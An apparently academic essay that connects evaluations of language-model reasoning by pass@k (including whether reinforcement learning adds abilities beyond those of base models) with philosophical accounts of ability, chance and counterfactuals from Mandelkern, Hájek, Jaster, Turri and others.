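In 2025, researchers disagreed over whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often. A base model has learned only to predict text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model samples answers to problems that a program can check, and the training makes correct answers more probable. Models trained this way do much better than their base models with one attempt per problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models can also solve problems that their base models cannot.

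They treated a problem as within a model's reach if at least one of k draws was correct, for k up to 1,024. For mathematics they used five base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, trained versions of these models, and six sets of problems. They sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts, without worked examples, although base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical text without such examples.

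Estimating pass@k does not require many separate batches of k draws. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), which uses the same measure on a different type of language model, gives the usual formula. If c of n draws on a problem are correct, the estimate is

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible batches of k that contain no correct draw. With 4 correct draws out of 200, the estimate of pass@50 is 0.69. Putting 4/200 into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.64, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

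The trained models did better on a single draw, as expected. As the number of draws, k, grew, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the benchmarks. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Two models trained with other methods, Oat-Zero and DAPO, began nearly 30 per cent ahead of their base models but still fell behind as k grew. During training, the average score on one draw rose while the share of problems solved within 256 draws fell.

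An invented example with two problems shows how the lines can cross. A base model solves problem A on 5 per cent of draws and problem B on 2 per cent. Training raises the chance on A to 90 per cent and lowers the chance on B to zero. On one draw, the trained model's average score is 0.45 and the base model's is 0.035. But the trained model can never average more than 0.5, because it never solves B. The base model overtakes it at 21 draws and averages 0.96 at 128.

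Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce the reasoning found in the trained models' answers, and that training had mostly made good answers more frequent. They limited this conclusion to the methods then in use, and suggested that training at larger scale or over many turns of interaction might do more. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, can add reasoning that the base model lacked.

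This conclusion could be wrong if a base model, like the integer guesser, solves extra problems at large k only because it makes a wider variety of guesses. Yue and colleagues gave two replies. First, programming problems showed the same pattern, and a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of test programs. Second, they examined mathematics problems from AIME'24 and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model got right on fewer than 5 per cent of draws.

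| Problem set | Model | Problems solved on under 5% of draws | Problems with at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
| GSM8K | Trained | 25 | 23 |
| AIME'24 | Base | 7 | 5 of 6 (one unclear) |
| AIME'24 | Trained | 6 | 4 |

Luck explains very little of the GSM8K result. The AIME'24 numbers are too small to show much beyond the fact that the base model sometimes reached a difficult answer by valid reasoning. The researchers checked only whether the model produced at least one sound solution to each problem. That is the right test for someone who thinks one success is enough for ability, but it doesn't measure what proportion of the correct answers were lucky.

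### Marking the reasoning as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reached a different conclusion by changing what counts as a success. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one draw in which both the chain of thought (CoT) and the answer are correct. The paper compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained by reinforcement learning, on five sets of mathematics problems. A smaller language model checked each chain of thought several times, and the paper reported results under three rules, accepting the reasoning if any, most or all of the checks approved it.

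Under this measure the base model lost much of its apparent advantage, because many of its correct answers followed from flawed reasoning. The trained model still scored highly under the strictest rule. The researchers also read many of the answers and found the same flaws. This does not directly contradict what Yue and colleagues found when they read answers, since they looked at different problems and only at the ones each model rarely solved. The newer measure also relies on a language model to mark the reasoning. Repeating the check guards against random slips, but not against a type of error that the marker always misses.

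*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) judges only final answers but requires more of them to be correct. It argues that, when answers are numbers, pass@k at large k reflects the number of attempts more than reasoning. Its alternative, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of draws is correct. With τ at 0.01, the integer guesser would fail every problem, but the one-in-fifty model would still pass its own. Popular training methods ranked differently under measures of this kind than they did on single draws. As τ approaches zero, Cover@τ becomes the share of problems for which p is above zero, as in the possibility account.

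Work from 2026 has not settled the disagreement. *The Flexibility Trap*, from January, still treats pass@k as the standard measure of a model's reasoning potential, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model has sampled it. A problem with a very low p therefore contributes nothing to training, even if the model could possibly solve it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, from June, disagrees with Yue and colleagues. It claims that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, can extend a model's reasoning ability beyond that of its base model.

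On the strict possibility account, no experiment could support that claim. Without a sampling cut-off, the base model could already write anything that the trained model can write, so we would know before drawing any samples that training adds no abilities. The experiments have a point only if "can" means something stronger than "has a chance above zero".

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes one way to strengthen it, using two thresholds to divide problems according to p. When p is below the lower threshold, set just above zero, a correct answer counts as effectively impossible. The model counts as capable when p is above the higher threshold, which marks reliable solving and is meant to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". Results vary most on the problems in between, which the model is still learning to solve.

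### Zero and nearly zero

The possibility account is right that a model cannot solve a problem under given sampling conditions if no draw could be correct, whether because a sampling cut-off rules out every correct answer or because every correct answer is longer than the length limit. A few philosophers dispute this principle for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2017 argument by Jack Spencer that someone may be able to do a thing that she does in no possible situation. But it is hard to see how such a case would arise for a program whose sampling rule fixes its possible outputs.

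Failed draws alone never establish that p is zero. If p were almost 0.003, 1,024 draws in a row would still fail about 5 per cent of the time. To show that p is zero, an evaluator has to find what in the sampling rule excludes the correct answers, and the result holds only for that rule. Yue and colleagues sampled with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, so when a trained model never solved a problem in their experiments, the threshold may have removed tokens that a correct answer needed. In that case, p would be above zero with the threshold switched off.

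The account is too generous when p is above zero, and a stricter cut-off on p corrects only part of the mistake. A stricter cut-off easily excludes UNIFORM. But the integer guesser has a p of 0.001, while a model that works through a very hard problem might reach the answer on only 7 draws in 10,000. Any cut-off that includes this model also includes the guesser. With 1,024 draws, the guesser has a 64 per cent chance of at least one correct answer and the model has a 51 per cent chance.

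## Ability as a conditional, or what happens if the agent tries

On the possibility account, a child who throws darts wildly can hit the bullseye, because a hit could happen. Conditional accounts require more than this. The simplest one has a long history, from David Hume in 1748 to the revised version of Moore's proposal that Austin attacked with his golfer:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A.

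Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory of conditionals gives "would" a precise meaning. On this theory, "If S tried to do A, S would do A" is true if S does A in the situation where S tries to do A and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one.

In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, Kittle (2023) explains why philosophers came to prefer "tried" to Moore's "chosen". People do some things without first choosing to, and a deliberate choice can spoil a skilled performance. As these philosophers use the word "trying", someone who tries to open a jar is doing, on purpose, whatever she thinks will open it. Her trying is not a separate mental event that comes before the action.

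Mandelkern and colleagues show what the simple analysis gets right by comparing two things that Susie, the small child with the darts, might do. She could hit the bullseye on her next throw, or she could say "The world is everything that is the case", the opening line of a famous work of philosophy. Both are possible but unusual. She can clearly say the sentence, but it is far from clear that she can hit the bullseye. The simple analysis explains the difference, because she would say the sentence if she tried.

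### Red sweets and normal breathing

Keith Lehrer described a man in 1968 who, like the golfer who dreads short putts, cannot bring himself to try. The man has a bowl of small red sweets in front of him and a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his arm, so if he tried to take a sweet, he would take it. The simple analysis therefore wrongly implies that he can take one.

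Peter Vranas gives a counterexample in the other direction. A healthy man called David can breathe normally for the next five minutes. But if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and it would stop being normal. The simple analysis therefore implies that he can't breathe normally.

A third difficulty involves a lift with crossed wires. The button for the second floor takes Susie to the third, and the button for the third takes her to the second. She doesn't know this, so if she tried to go to the second floor she would arrive at the third. The simple analysis therefore implies that she can't go to the second floor. But she might well press 3 and end up there, and "she might go to the second floor, but she can't" sounds like a contradiction.

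The breathing and the lift cause trouble because the simple analysis considers only an attempt at A itself, when a person may bring A about by trying to do something else. Chisholm had suggested in 1964 that the two actions could differ. Mandelkern and colleagues developed the idea into their act conditional analysis:

S can do A if and only if there is some practically available action B such that S would do A if S tried to do B.

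B is often the same action as A, but it doesn't have to be. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to play the piano for a while, and Susie can reach the second floor because she would get there if she tried to press 3.

The phrase "practically available" is meant to handle the case of the phobic man and the sweets. Roughly, an action is practically available to someone if she could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing A or of not doing A, which usually requires her to know what it would lead to. The phobic man could not reasonably decide to take a sweet, so no action available to him would result in his taking one. Availability also depends on the conversation. A man who has decided to see a film may truly say that he isn't able to come to dinner, and a friend may truly reply that he is, because he could skip the film.

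### Can he try?

Kittle thinks the sweets still defeat the analysis, because people can have a phobia without knowing it. Suppose the man considers the sweets, sees no reason not to have one, decides to take one, and only then finds that he can't reach for the bowl. Taking a sweet now counts as practically available, and he would still take one if he tried, so the act conditional analysis implies that he can.

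Kittle argues that an earlier repair, proposed by Chisholm in 1967, also fails. It requires that nothing causally rule out the attempt. Kittle imagines Kasumi, who doesn't know that she is in a prize draw. There is a 0.01 per cent chance that someone will ring in five minutes to say she has won a car, which she could then claim by giving her details. Nobody rings. But nothing had ruled out the call, so nothing had ruled out her trying to claim the car, and if she had tried she would have got it. On Chisholm's account, then, getting the car was within her power all along. This is plainly wrong, because a small chance that she will try does not make her able to try.

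Kittle traces these failures to circularity. If trying is just acting with a purpose, then asking whether someone can try repeats the original question about ability. Either practical availability leaves out something about being able to try, and there will be more counterexamples like the phobic man, or it captures all of it, in which case it is already an account of ability and the conditional is unnecessary. Mandelkern and colleagues say they aim to clarify ability, not reduce it to something else, so they can't be charged with a failed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls their theory incomplete, because they don't explain what makes a sweet practically available to most people but not to the phobic man.

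Kittle also objects that people use "able" for things that cannot try to do anything, such as an asteroid able to cause a mass extinction. Mandelkern and colleagues had an answer for some of these cases. When people say that a lift is able to carry 3,000 pounds, the person who loads it does the trying. Mandelkern later tested this with a cable that has a 30 per cent chance of snapping under that load. The chance that the lift is able to carry the load then seems to be 70 per cent, which is the chance that it does so if someone loads it. He concedes that a black hole is able to absorb a galaxy without anyone trying anything, and he thinks "able" there means only that this can happen.

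In this respect a language model is more like the lift than the black hole. We can ask what happens if someone sends it a problem, so a draw can stand in for an attempt, whether or not the model itself tries.

### When failure has some chance

Even if a draw counts as an attempt, the word "would" is a problem when the outcome depends on chance. In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek considers a coin that nobody will ever toss. He argues that "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false, because there is no particular way a chancy process would turn out. He thinks it would be false even if the chance of tails were only one in a million.

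It is tempting to reply that a very high chance of heads is enough to make the sentence true. Hájek reduces this reply to absurdity with a coin whose chance of heads is 0.999999:

1. Suppose that whatever has a chance this high would happen.
2. Imagine 100 million tosses. The first would land heads, so would the second, and so on for every toss.
3. So all 100 million would land heads.
4. But the chance of 100 million heads is about 4 × 10^−44, so the chance of at least one tail is far higher than 0.999999.
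5. By the same supposition, at least one toss would land tails, which contradicts step 3.

Requiring a higher chance does not help, because Hájek can choose a more heavily biased coin and toss it more times. Someone could avoid the contradiction by refusing, at step 3, to combine the claims about each toss, but it is hard to see how each toss would land heads if not all of them would. Hájek therefore rejects the supposition.

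Schwarz's *Kocurek on chance and would* sets out a shorter argument for the same conclusion: if someone flipped the coin, there would be a chance of tails; so it could land tails; so it is not true that it would land heads. Schwarz credits Kocurek with noticing that this reasoning fails when the supposition is stronger. If someone flipped the coin and it landed heads, there would still have been a chance of tails before it landed, but it doesn't follow that the coin could have landed tails on that same supposition. The inference from "a chance" to "could" therefore doesn't always hold, but Hájek's argument about the 100 million tosses doesn't use it.

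In David Lewis's 1973 theory, "would" means roughly that the outcome occurs in all of the nearest situations where the supposition holds, and "might" means that it occurs in at least one. If chance puts successes and failures equally near, "would succeed" is false and "might succeed" is true. *A note on Lewis on counterfactual dependence in a chancy world* (1999) reports that Lewis later refined the theory so that "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" could be true in a world governed partly by chance, and argues that the refinement fails. Even if the refinement worked, it would help little with a model whose chance of success is 0.02, since nobody thinks that such a model *would* succeed.

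If Hájek is right, the simple analysis implies that a model with p below 1 cannot solve the problem. This excludes the one-in-fifty model, but it also excludes Codex on the task of adding one to every number in a list, where p was 0.9. Some philosophers have used "might" instead of "would" in the analysis. A model can then solve any problem for which p is above zero, so this version has the same difficulties with random text as the possibility account.

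The act conditional analysis doesn't remove the dilemma if sending the prompt is the only relevant action. Mandelkern and colleagues soften it by treating "Susie would hit the bullseye if she tried" as neither determinately true nor determinately false. But the corresponding conditional would also be indeterminate for both a model with p at 0.02 and a model with p at 0.9, which an evaluator wants to tell apart.

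Hájek's argument still applies even though most sampling programs only imitate chance, because he argues from imprecision as well as from chance. In these programs, the seed determines the answer. But the supposition "if someone drew an answer" is imprecise, since it doesn't specify a seed and some seeds lead to wrong answers.

### The chance of being able

Mandelkern's solution is to ask how probable a claim of ability is. Susie hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws, and she will throw at 3 pm. The chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye then seems to be 0.1 per cent. Similarly, if a pianist has a 20 per cent chance of playing Beethoven's *Hammerklavier* sonata without a mistake when he tries, there seems to be a 20 per cent chance that he can.

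Perhaps people who give these answers are ignoring the word "able" and giving the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye. Mandelkern tests this with a case where the chance that someone can do something differs from the chance that she will. A coach is equally likely to pick any of five basketball players to take the next free throw. One of them, Ginger, makes 10 per cent of her free throws. The chance that Ginger makes this one is 2 per cent, since the coach has to pick her and she has to score. But if the coach asks an assistant what the chance is that Ginger *can* make it, the natural answer is still 10 per cent.

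| Case | Chance that she tries | Chance that she succeeds if she tries | Chance that she succeeds | Judged chance that she is able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susie will certainly throw | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Susie may or may not throw | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Ginger is one of five candidates | 20% | 10% | 2% | 10% |

Past-tense ability claims are less clear in English. Boylan and Schultheis point out in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis* that "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" is often taken to mean that he did lift it. Hindi has separate verb forms for the meaning that implies success and the one that doesn't. A Hindi speaker told Mandelkern that, the day after the game, the ability claim about Ginger has a probability of 10 per cent in the form that doesn't imply success, while "Ginger made a free throw" has a probability of 2 per cent. Judgements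 about the corresponding French sentences agreed.

In every case, the judged chance of being able equals the chance of success given an attempt:

P(S can do A) = P(S does A, given that S tries to do A)

Most philosophers accept a similar rule for simple conditionals. The probability of "if I flip this coin, it will land heads" is the probability of heads given a flip, or one half. If "Ginger can make this shot" means "if Ginger tries to make this shot, she will", the formula follows. The possibility account wrongly puts the probability for Susie close to 100 per cent. Mandelkern accepts that the simple analysis fails for the lift with crossed wires and for David's breathing. He argues only that its replacement should agree with the formula in ordinary cases, as the act conditional analysis usually does.

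For a sampled model, this replaces the choice between "never able" and "always able" with a number. Before a draw, there is a 2 per cent chance that the one-in-fifty model can solve the problem on that draw, and a 90 per cent chance that Codex can add one to every number in the list. Hájek's 100 million tosses cause no contradiction either, because a high probability that a toss would land heads does not make it true that it would. Each toss would very probably land heads, but it is very improbable that all of them would.

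This account requires a theory of conditionals that Hájek would reject. On Lewis's theory, "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is certainly false of a fair coin, so its probability is zero, not one half. Mandelkern notes this and lists several theories that do give one half, but doesn't choose between them. All of them have to explain the 10 per cent chance that Ginger would have scored when the coach leaves her on the bench. If nothing settles whether she would have scored, it is hard to say what has a 10 per cent chance of being true. Stefánsson (2017) proposes that there are facts about what would have happened that nobody can observe and that don't depend on anything else. Readers who find such facts mysterious will prefer Hájek's view.

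The problem is easier for a model when an operator has already set the seed for the next draw, because there is then an ordinary fact about what the model would write if someone sent the prompt. The 2 per cent measures only our ignorance of that fact. If the randomness comes from a physical source of noise, a prompt that nobody sends raises the same problem as Ginger on the bench.

### Whether ability needs control

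Many philosophers think that Susie isn't able to hit the bullseye even if she is about to hit it, because she doesn't control the result. Mandelkern describes several ways to build control into the meaning of "can". On Melissa Fusco's account, S can do A only if, given how things have gone so far, S's own powers could make it certain that S does A. Other accounts require a good enough chance of success.

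Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, keeps the idea that "can" expresses possibility and gives it a causal presupposition. "S can do A" presupposes that whenever S does A in one of the relevant possible situations, some state of S is causally sufficient for it. Suppose an expert and a beginner each throw a dart. If the air is still and nobody jogs her arm, the expert's intention to throw is enough to bring about a hit. The beginner's intention is not enough, because his movement also depends on factors that amount to luck.

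Mandelkern objects that none of these accounts yields 0.1 per cent, the right number for Susie. Everyone is certain that she has no control over hitting the bullseye, so if ability requires control, the chance that she is able to hit it should be zero. On Santorio's account, the question should sound defective, because everyone knows that its presupposition is false. People who answered anyway would say zero, or nearly 100 per cent if they ignored the presupposition.

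Santorio's best evidence comes from sentences about lotteries. Suppose that Ava holds a ticket in a fair lottery. It sounds wrong to say either "Ava is able to win the lottery" or "Ava is unable to win the lottery". A failed presupposition explains both. Mandelkern can explain why nobody says that Ava is able to win, since on his view it is very improbable that she is. But then it is very probable that she is unable to win, and people still don't like to say so. He could reply that people are just as reluctant to say "her ticket will lose" before the draw, however long the odds.

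Santorio also considers a case in which Maria is about to throw at a target. He looks at the claim that if she is going to hit it by pure luck, she is able to hit it this time. If success always implied ability, this claim would be a truth of logic, but it doesn't sound like one. Mandelkern replies that many truths of logic sound odd, and that he is "somewhat inclined" to think this is one of them.

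The dispute rests on little evidence. Mandelkern relies on his own intuitions, informal polling, and a few speakers of Hindi and French, and he did not run an experiment. He rules out the possibility that people confuse "can" with "will", but someone who hears "What's the chance that Ginger can make this shot?" may take it as a loose way of asking what chance Ginger *has* of making it if she tries. The answer to that question would be 10 per cent even with Ginger on the bench, so this reading would produce every number in the table, whatever "can" means. Asking about inability could separate the two explanations. If Mandelkern is right, people should say that there is a 99.9 per cent chance that Susie is *unable* to hit the bullseye.

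### Tickets, seeds and decks

The act conditional analysis sometimes differs from the simple one about these chances. In Mandelkern's first such case, Louise is thinking of buying a ticket in a lottery with 1,000 numbers, one of which will win. He finds two natural answers to "What's the chance that Louise can win?" If her options are to buy a ticket or not, the answer is one in a thousand. If each numbered ticket is a separate option, the answer is 100 per cent, because one ticket is sure to win and she can buy any of them.

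Seeds can be treated like tickets. Suppose an operator may choose any seed from 1 to 1,000, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a correct answer. If the only option is to run the model, the chance that it can solve the problem is 2 per cent. If each seed is a separate option, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^1000, which is within two billionths of 1.

An example that Timothy Williamson suggested to Mandelkern and colleagues shows why the larger number is usually misleading. Lizzie is in a falling plane, in front of a panel of 100 buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the rest ignite the fuel. She can press any button, but she doesn't know which is the right one, so pressing it isn't practically available to her as a way to turn on the autopilot. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn it on, she shouldn't say "I can". Someone who knew the panel could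 still say that Lizzie can do it and just has to press the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues accept both ways of speaking, the first relative to what the agent knows and the second relative to all the facts.

An operator might say that a model can solve a problem because some seed must work. If the first answer is final, the operator is in Lizzie's position. If there is time to try many seeds and a way to check the answers, the operator can find a working seed, just as Lizzie could find the right button if the other 99 did nothing.

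The second case is harder for the act conditional analysis. Ann has two well-shuffled decks of cards and may draw one card, from either deck, without looking. What is the chance that she can draw a club? A quarter of the cards in each deck are clubs, and one quarter seems the right answer. But if drawing from the first deck and drawing from the second are separate options, the analysis requires only that one of the two draws would produce a club. The chance of that is

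1/4 + 1/4 − (1/4 × 1/4) = 7/16

or about 44 per cent. Mandelkern admits that this may be a serious problem. He suggests that the fault may lie in how people judge conditionals. Many of the people he asked also said one quarter when the question was whether one of the decks is such that, if Ann draws from it, she gets a club. For that question, the arithmetic gives 7/16. He also cites experimental evidence from Santorio and Wellwood that people make strange judgements about the probabilities of conditionals joined by "or".

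Mandelkern doesn't discuss language models here, but his two answers equal the pass@1 and pass@2 of a model with a success chance of 1/4. Its pass@1 is 1/4, and its pass@2 is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. The numbers match because, with k decks as separate options, the chance that at least one has a club on top is 1 − (3/4)^k, which is also the formula for pass@k at p = 1/4. The same formula applies to k independent seeds. Lottery tickets differ because exactly one wins, so their chances add.

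| Separate options | Decks, p = 1/4 | Seeds, p = 0.02 | Tickets, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 50 | above 0.999 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 1 |

Ann will still draw a club only a quarter of the time, however many decks she has, because she gets one card and can't tell which deck to choose. With two decks, she could succeed 7/16 of the time only if she saw the top cards first, or drew from both decks and kept the better card. An evaluator who reports pass@2 has done the equivalent of drawing from both decks. If one quarter is the right answer about Ann, pass@k for k above 1 is not the chance that a model can solve a problem on a single draw.

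Pass@k does give the chance that a model has a different ability, the ability to solve the problem at least once in k draws. Mandelkern's formula applies to any action, including this one. The chance that the one-in-fifty model can solve the problem at least once in fifty draws is its pass@50, or 64 per cent. The chance that it can solve the problem on all of the next fifty draws is about 10^−85. An evaluator who says only that the model "can solve the problem" hasn't said which of these actions she means.

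### From one draw to a general ability

All these chances concern specific ability, on one draw or one batch of draws. "There is a 2 per cent chance that the model can solve this now" doesn't mean that the model has 2 per cent of a general ability, or a 2 per cent chance of having one. Mandelkern restricts his argument to specific abilities and grants that general ability very plausibly involves control. The strict evaluator can therefore accept everything he says about Susie and Ginger and still deny that the one-in-fifty model can, in general, solve the problem.

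Mandelkern and colleagues propose that someone has the general ability to do A if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, some available action would lead to A. Which situations count as normal depends on the action and the conversation. For "George can make great ratatouille", the normal situations are those in which George has the ingredients and the pans.

Kittle objects that some actions have no normal conditions. Suppose Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Neither can do it in silence or with both kinds of music playing. Both have the ability, but no single set of conditions lets them both exercise it. People also ask about plainly abnormal conditions, as when an army officer wants to know whether a bridge will hold soldiers marching in step. Kittle concludes that the speaker's intentions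 have to determine which conditions matter, which makes the word "normal" redundant.

Two models can differ as Mary and Marty do if one solves a problem only when the prompt includes worked examples and the other solves it only when the prompt has none. Neither prompt is the normal one, so an evaluator comparing the models has to say which prompt she means or allow each model its own prompt.

When the prompt and the sampling settings are fixed, the proportion of successful draws still has to be suitable. The model solves the problem on one draw in fifty, and Mandelkern and colleagues leave it to context to determine whether that is enough.

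## Ability as reliability, or how often success must come

Reliability accounts start from the proportion of successes, which the conditional accounts brought in only at the end. One success is too few on these accounts, but nobody has to succeed every time. Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, gives the most detailed version, which she calls the success view:

S has the ability to do A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A.

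### What the success view counts

Jaster calls the proportion the modal success rate. It is a fraction:

modal success rate = (relevant situations in which S intends to do A and does it) / (relevant situations in which S intends to do A)

She distinguishes it from a track record, which covers only what has actually happened. A beginner who has thrown two darts and hit the bullseye twice has a perfect track record but probably a very low modal success rate. The track record is only evidence about that rate, just as 20 correct answers in 1,000 draws are only evidence about a model's success chance p. The success view would count p.

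Jaster uses "intends" and not "tries" because trying may itself be an action. If it is, an account based on trying could explain the ability to try only in terms of trying to try. Using "intends" also helps with people who cannot begin to act. If we hold a patient's coma fixed, she doesn't intend to raise her arm in any relevant situation, so the fraction is zero over zero and she lacks the ability. Similarly, if we hold fixed the man's phobia of red sweets, he either never intends to take one or intends to and fails, so he lacks the ability to take one.

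A language model may have no intentions, but Jaster has a second version of her view for abilities that don't involve any, such as hearing or digesting. It replaces the intention with a trigger, and doing A in response to that trigger counts as a success. Sound is the trigger for hearing, and a prompt that poses a problem is an obvious trigger for a model's solving it. Jaster is writing about agents, so applying this version to models extends her view.

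The view also leads to Kenny's conclusion about the man with the face-down cards. He always succeeds when he intends to pick a card that is red or black, but only half the time when he intends to pick a red one or intends to pick a black one. With any cut-off above one half, he is therefore able to pick a red-or-black card, but is not able to pick a red card and is not able to pick a black card.

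### Degrees, contexts and occasions

Abilities come in degrees, and in the simplest case the degree is the modal success rate. Jaster adds a second dimension, the quality of the performance. Two pianists may both get through a piece every time, one beautifully and one badly. She offers a toy formula that combines the two:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

R is the proportion of situations in which the person does the thing at all, and A is the average quality of the performances, with a failure scored as 0 and an ideal performance as 1. The multipliers m and n show how much each dimension matters in the conversation. Suppose one model writes an acceptable proof on 80 per cent of draws, always of quality 0.5, and another on 50 per cent, always of quality 1. The first model has an R of 0.8 and an A of 0.4, and the second has 0.5 for both. The first model scores higher if m and n are equal, and the second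 scores higher if only quality matters.

The average isn't always the right measure of quality. Jaster thinks we sometimes judge a pianist by her best performance, an emergency doctor perhaps by his worst, and a fund manager by the average. Evaluators of models make the same choice when they report pass@k, all-k success or the score on a single draw.

The context of the conversation sets a threshold on the scale, and anyone above it has the ability without qualification. The context also determines which situations are relevant, which is how Jaster separates general from specific ability. Suppose Fred has trained to do handstands but has a broken arm. To assess his general ability, we hold fixed his stable features, such as his muscles and sense of balance, and let the condition of his arm vary. He then succeeds often enough. To assess his specific ability, we also hold the broken arm fixed,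 and he no longer succeeds often enough.

There are many specific abilities in between, depending on how much of the situation we hold fixed. If we hold everything fixed, we get what Jaster, following Honoré, calls a particular ability. Assuming determinism, only the actual situation is then relevant, so the success rate is either 0 or 1, and anyone who intends to do something and does it was able to do it. The success principle therefore holds on the success view, but only for particular abilities. For a model, a particular ability is the ability to solve a problem with one particular seed.

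This may also explain the judgements about chance that Mandelkern collected. Ginger makes 10 per cent of her free throws. If ability requires a success rate of at least, say, one half, it should be certain that she is unable to make the next one. But if people are thinking of her specific ability, and she is about to throw, there is a 10 per cent chance that she has it. Anyone who agrees with Austin that a golfer can miss a putt he had the specific ability to hole needs a less extreme account of specific ability, which lets at least a few details of the occasion vary.

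A threshold can also be a chance of success rather than a proportion of situations. In *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, Willer works with the idea of a good chance of success, while trying to preserve a single core meaning for all uses of "can". A defender of the possibility account can also concede that people often want reliability. Schwarz's post *Ability, control, and chance* defends the simple possibility account partly by arguing that the concept of ability is ambiguous between a weaker and a stronger sense. If so, the generous and the strict evaluator could each be using the word correctly.

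### Good odds and control

Even a high success rate may leave out something that matters to ability. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, gives the example of rolling a number lower than six with a fair die. The chance is five in six, and it hardly depends on the circumstances. Yet someone who rolls a three hasn't exercised an ability to roll low numbers.

Kikkert therefore separates two ways in which success can be robust. Global availability is how widely an action is open to someone across different circumstances. Someone has local control over a particular performance only if she would also have succeeded in all situations that differ very slightly from the actual one. A learner driver may park with local control in an empty street and still be unable to park in most places. Low rolls of a die are globally available, but nobody has local control over them.

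Kikkert uses long tasks to argue that ability requires success in *all* the nearest situations. Suppose a translator correctly translates all 100 sentences of a text, having had a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, her chance of getting the whole text right was 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If ability allowed for small risks of error, she might exercise her ability on every sentence without exercising an ability to translate the text. Kikkert thinks this is wrong, and concludes that even a small risk is too much if the situation in which the error occurs is close enough.

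The condition is very demanding for a sampled model. Changing the seed is about the smallest change possible, and no seed is more normal than another. If other seeds count as very near situations, a correct draw is an exercise of ability only when nearly every seed leads to a correct answer. Codex would then exercise no ability when it correctly adds one to every number in a list, because one draw in ten fails, and that seems too harsh. A simpler description of the translator's case is that translating one sentence and translating a hundred are different tasks with different success rates. The die is the harder case for the success view, because raising the cut-off does not remove it. A die with a thousand faces, for example, gives a number below 1,000 on 99.9 per cent of rolls.

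### Hits, goals and first steps

Other examples suggest that a high rate is not even necessary. Turri, in *Unreliable Knowledge*, argues that people can achieve things through abilities that usually fail. His target is the view that knowledge must come from a reliable process, where "reliable" means that considerably more than half of the results are right. The argument is short:

1. Achievements don't require reliable abilities.
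2. If achievements don't require reliable abilities, then unreliable knowledge is possible.
3. So unreliable knowledge is possible.

Only the first premise bears on what ability is. Turri supports it with three cases. Ted Williams, whom he considers the best hitter in baseball history, got a hit about four times in ten in his best season. Alexander Ovechkin, the leading scorer in the National Hockey League from 2005 to 2010, scored 269 goals from 2,159 shots, or about one in eight. Geno, an eleven-month-old, lets go of the couch and takes his first two steps. He is a highly unreliable walker, but the steps are an achievement and show an ability that is beginning to develop. "Unreliability does not equal inability", Turri writes, and compares a weak ability to an unreliable lighter that sometimes lights a candle.

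One objection is that Williams *was* reliable at getting a hit four times in ten. Turri replies that this gives up the original claim that a reliable ability mostly succeeds. The objection doesn't help the success view either, because by the same reasoning the one-in-fifty model is perfectly reliable at being right one time in fifty, and a fair die is perfectly reliable at showing a six one time in six.

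Meeker (2022), in *Abilism Ascendant?*, answers each of Turri's examples. He argues that a baby who can't repeat his first steps was stumbling rather than walking, and that a baby who can repeat them already had a reliable ability to walk, at least over short distances. Meeker compares this to learning to ride a bicycle, where balance suddenly "clicks". Sudden learning of this kind fits bicycles better than violins or second languages, which people usually learn over a long period of getting things right some of the time.

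Meeker gives two replies about baseball. First, a batter can do his job without getting a hit. Williams reached base, by a hit or otherwise, on more than 55 per cent of his turns that season. Second, a hit in a major-league game is an adversarial achievement, because the pitcher and eight fielders are trying to prevent it. Meeker says that major-league players would put the ball in play over 90 per cent of the time against a machine throwing at 85 miles an hour. Their hits in games come from this reliable ability, under conditions that make success rare.

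Meeker also invents a competition to find Waldo, the hidden character in a series of picture books, within ten seconds. Most competitors find him in 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures, but one competitor, Amanda, finds him in 40 per cent. She usually fails, but when she does, she runs out of time without an answer. She never mistakes anyone else for Waldo, so nearly all the beliefs she does form about where he is are true.

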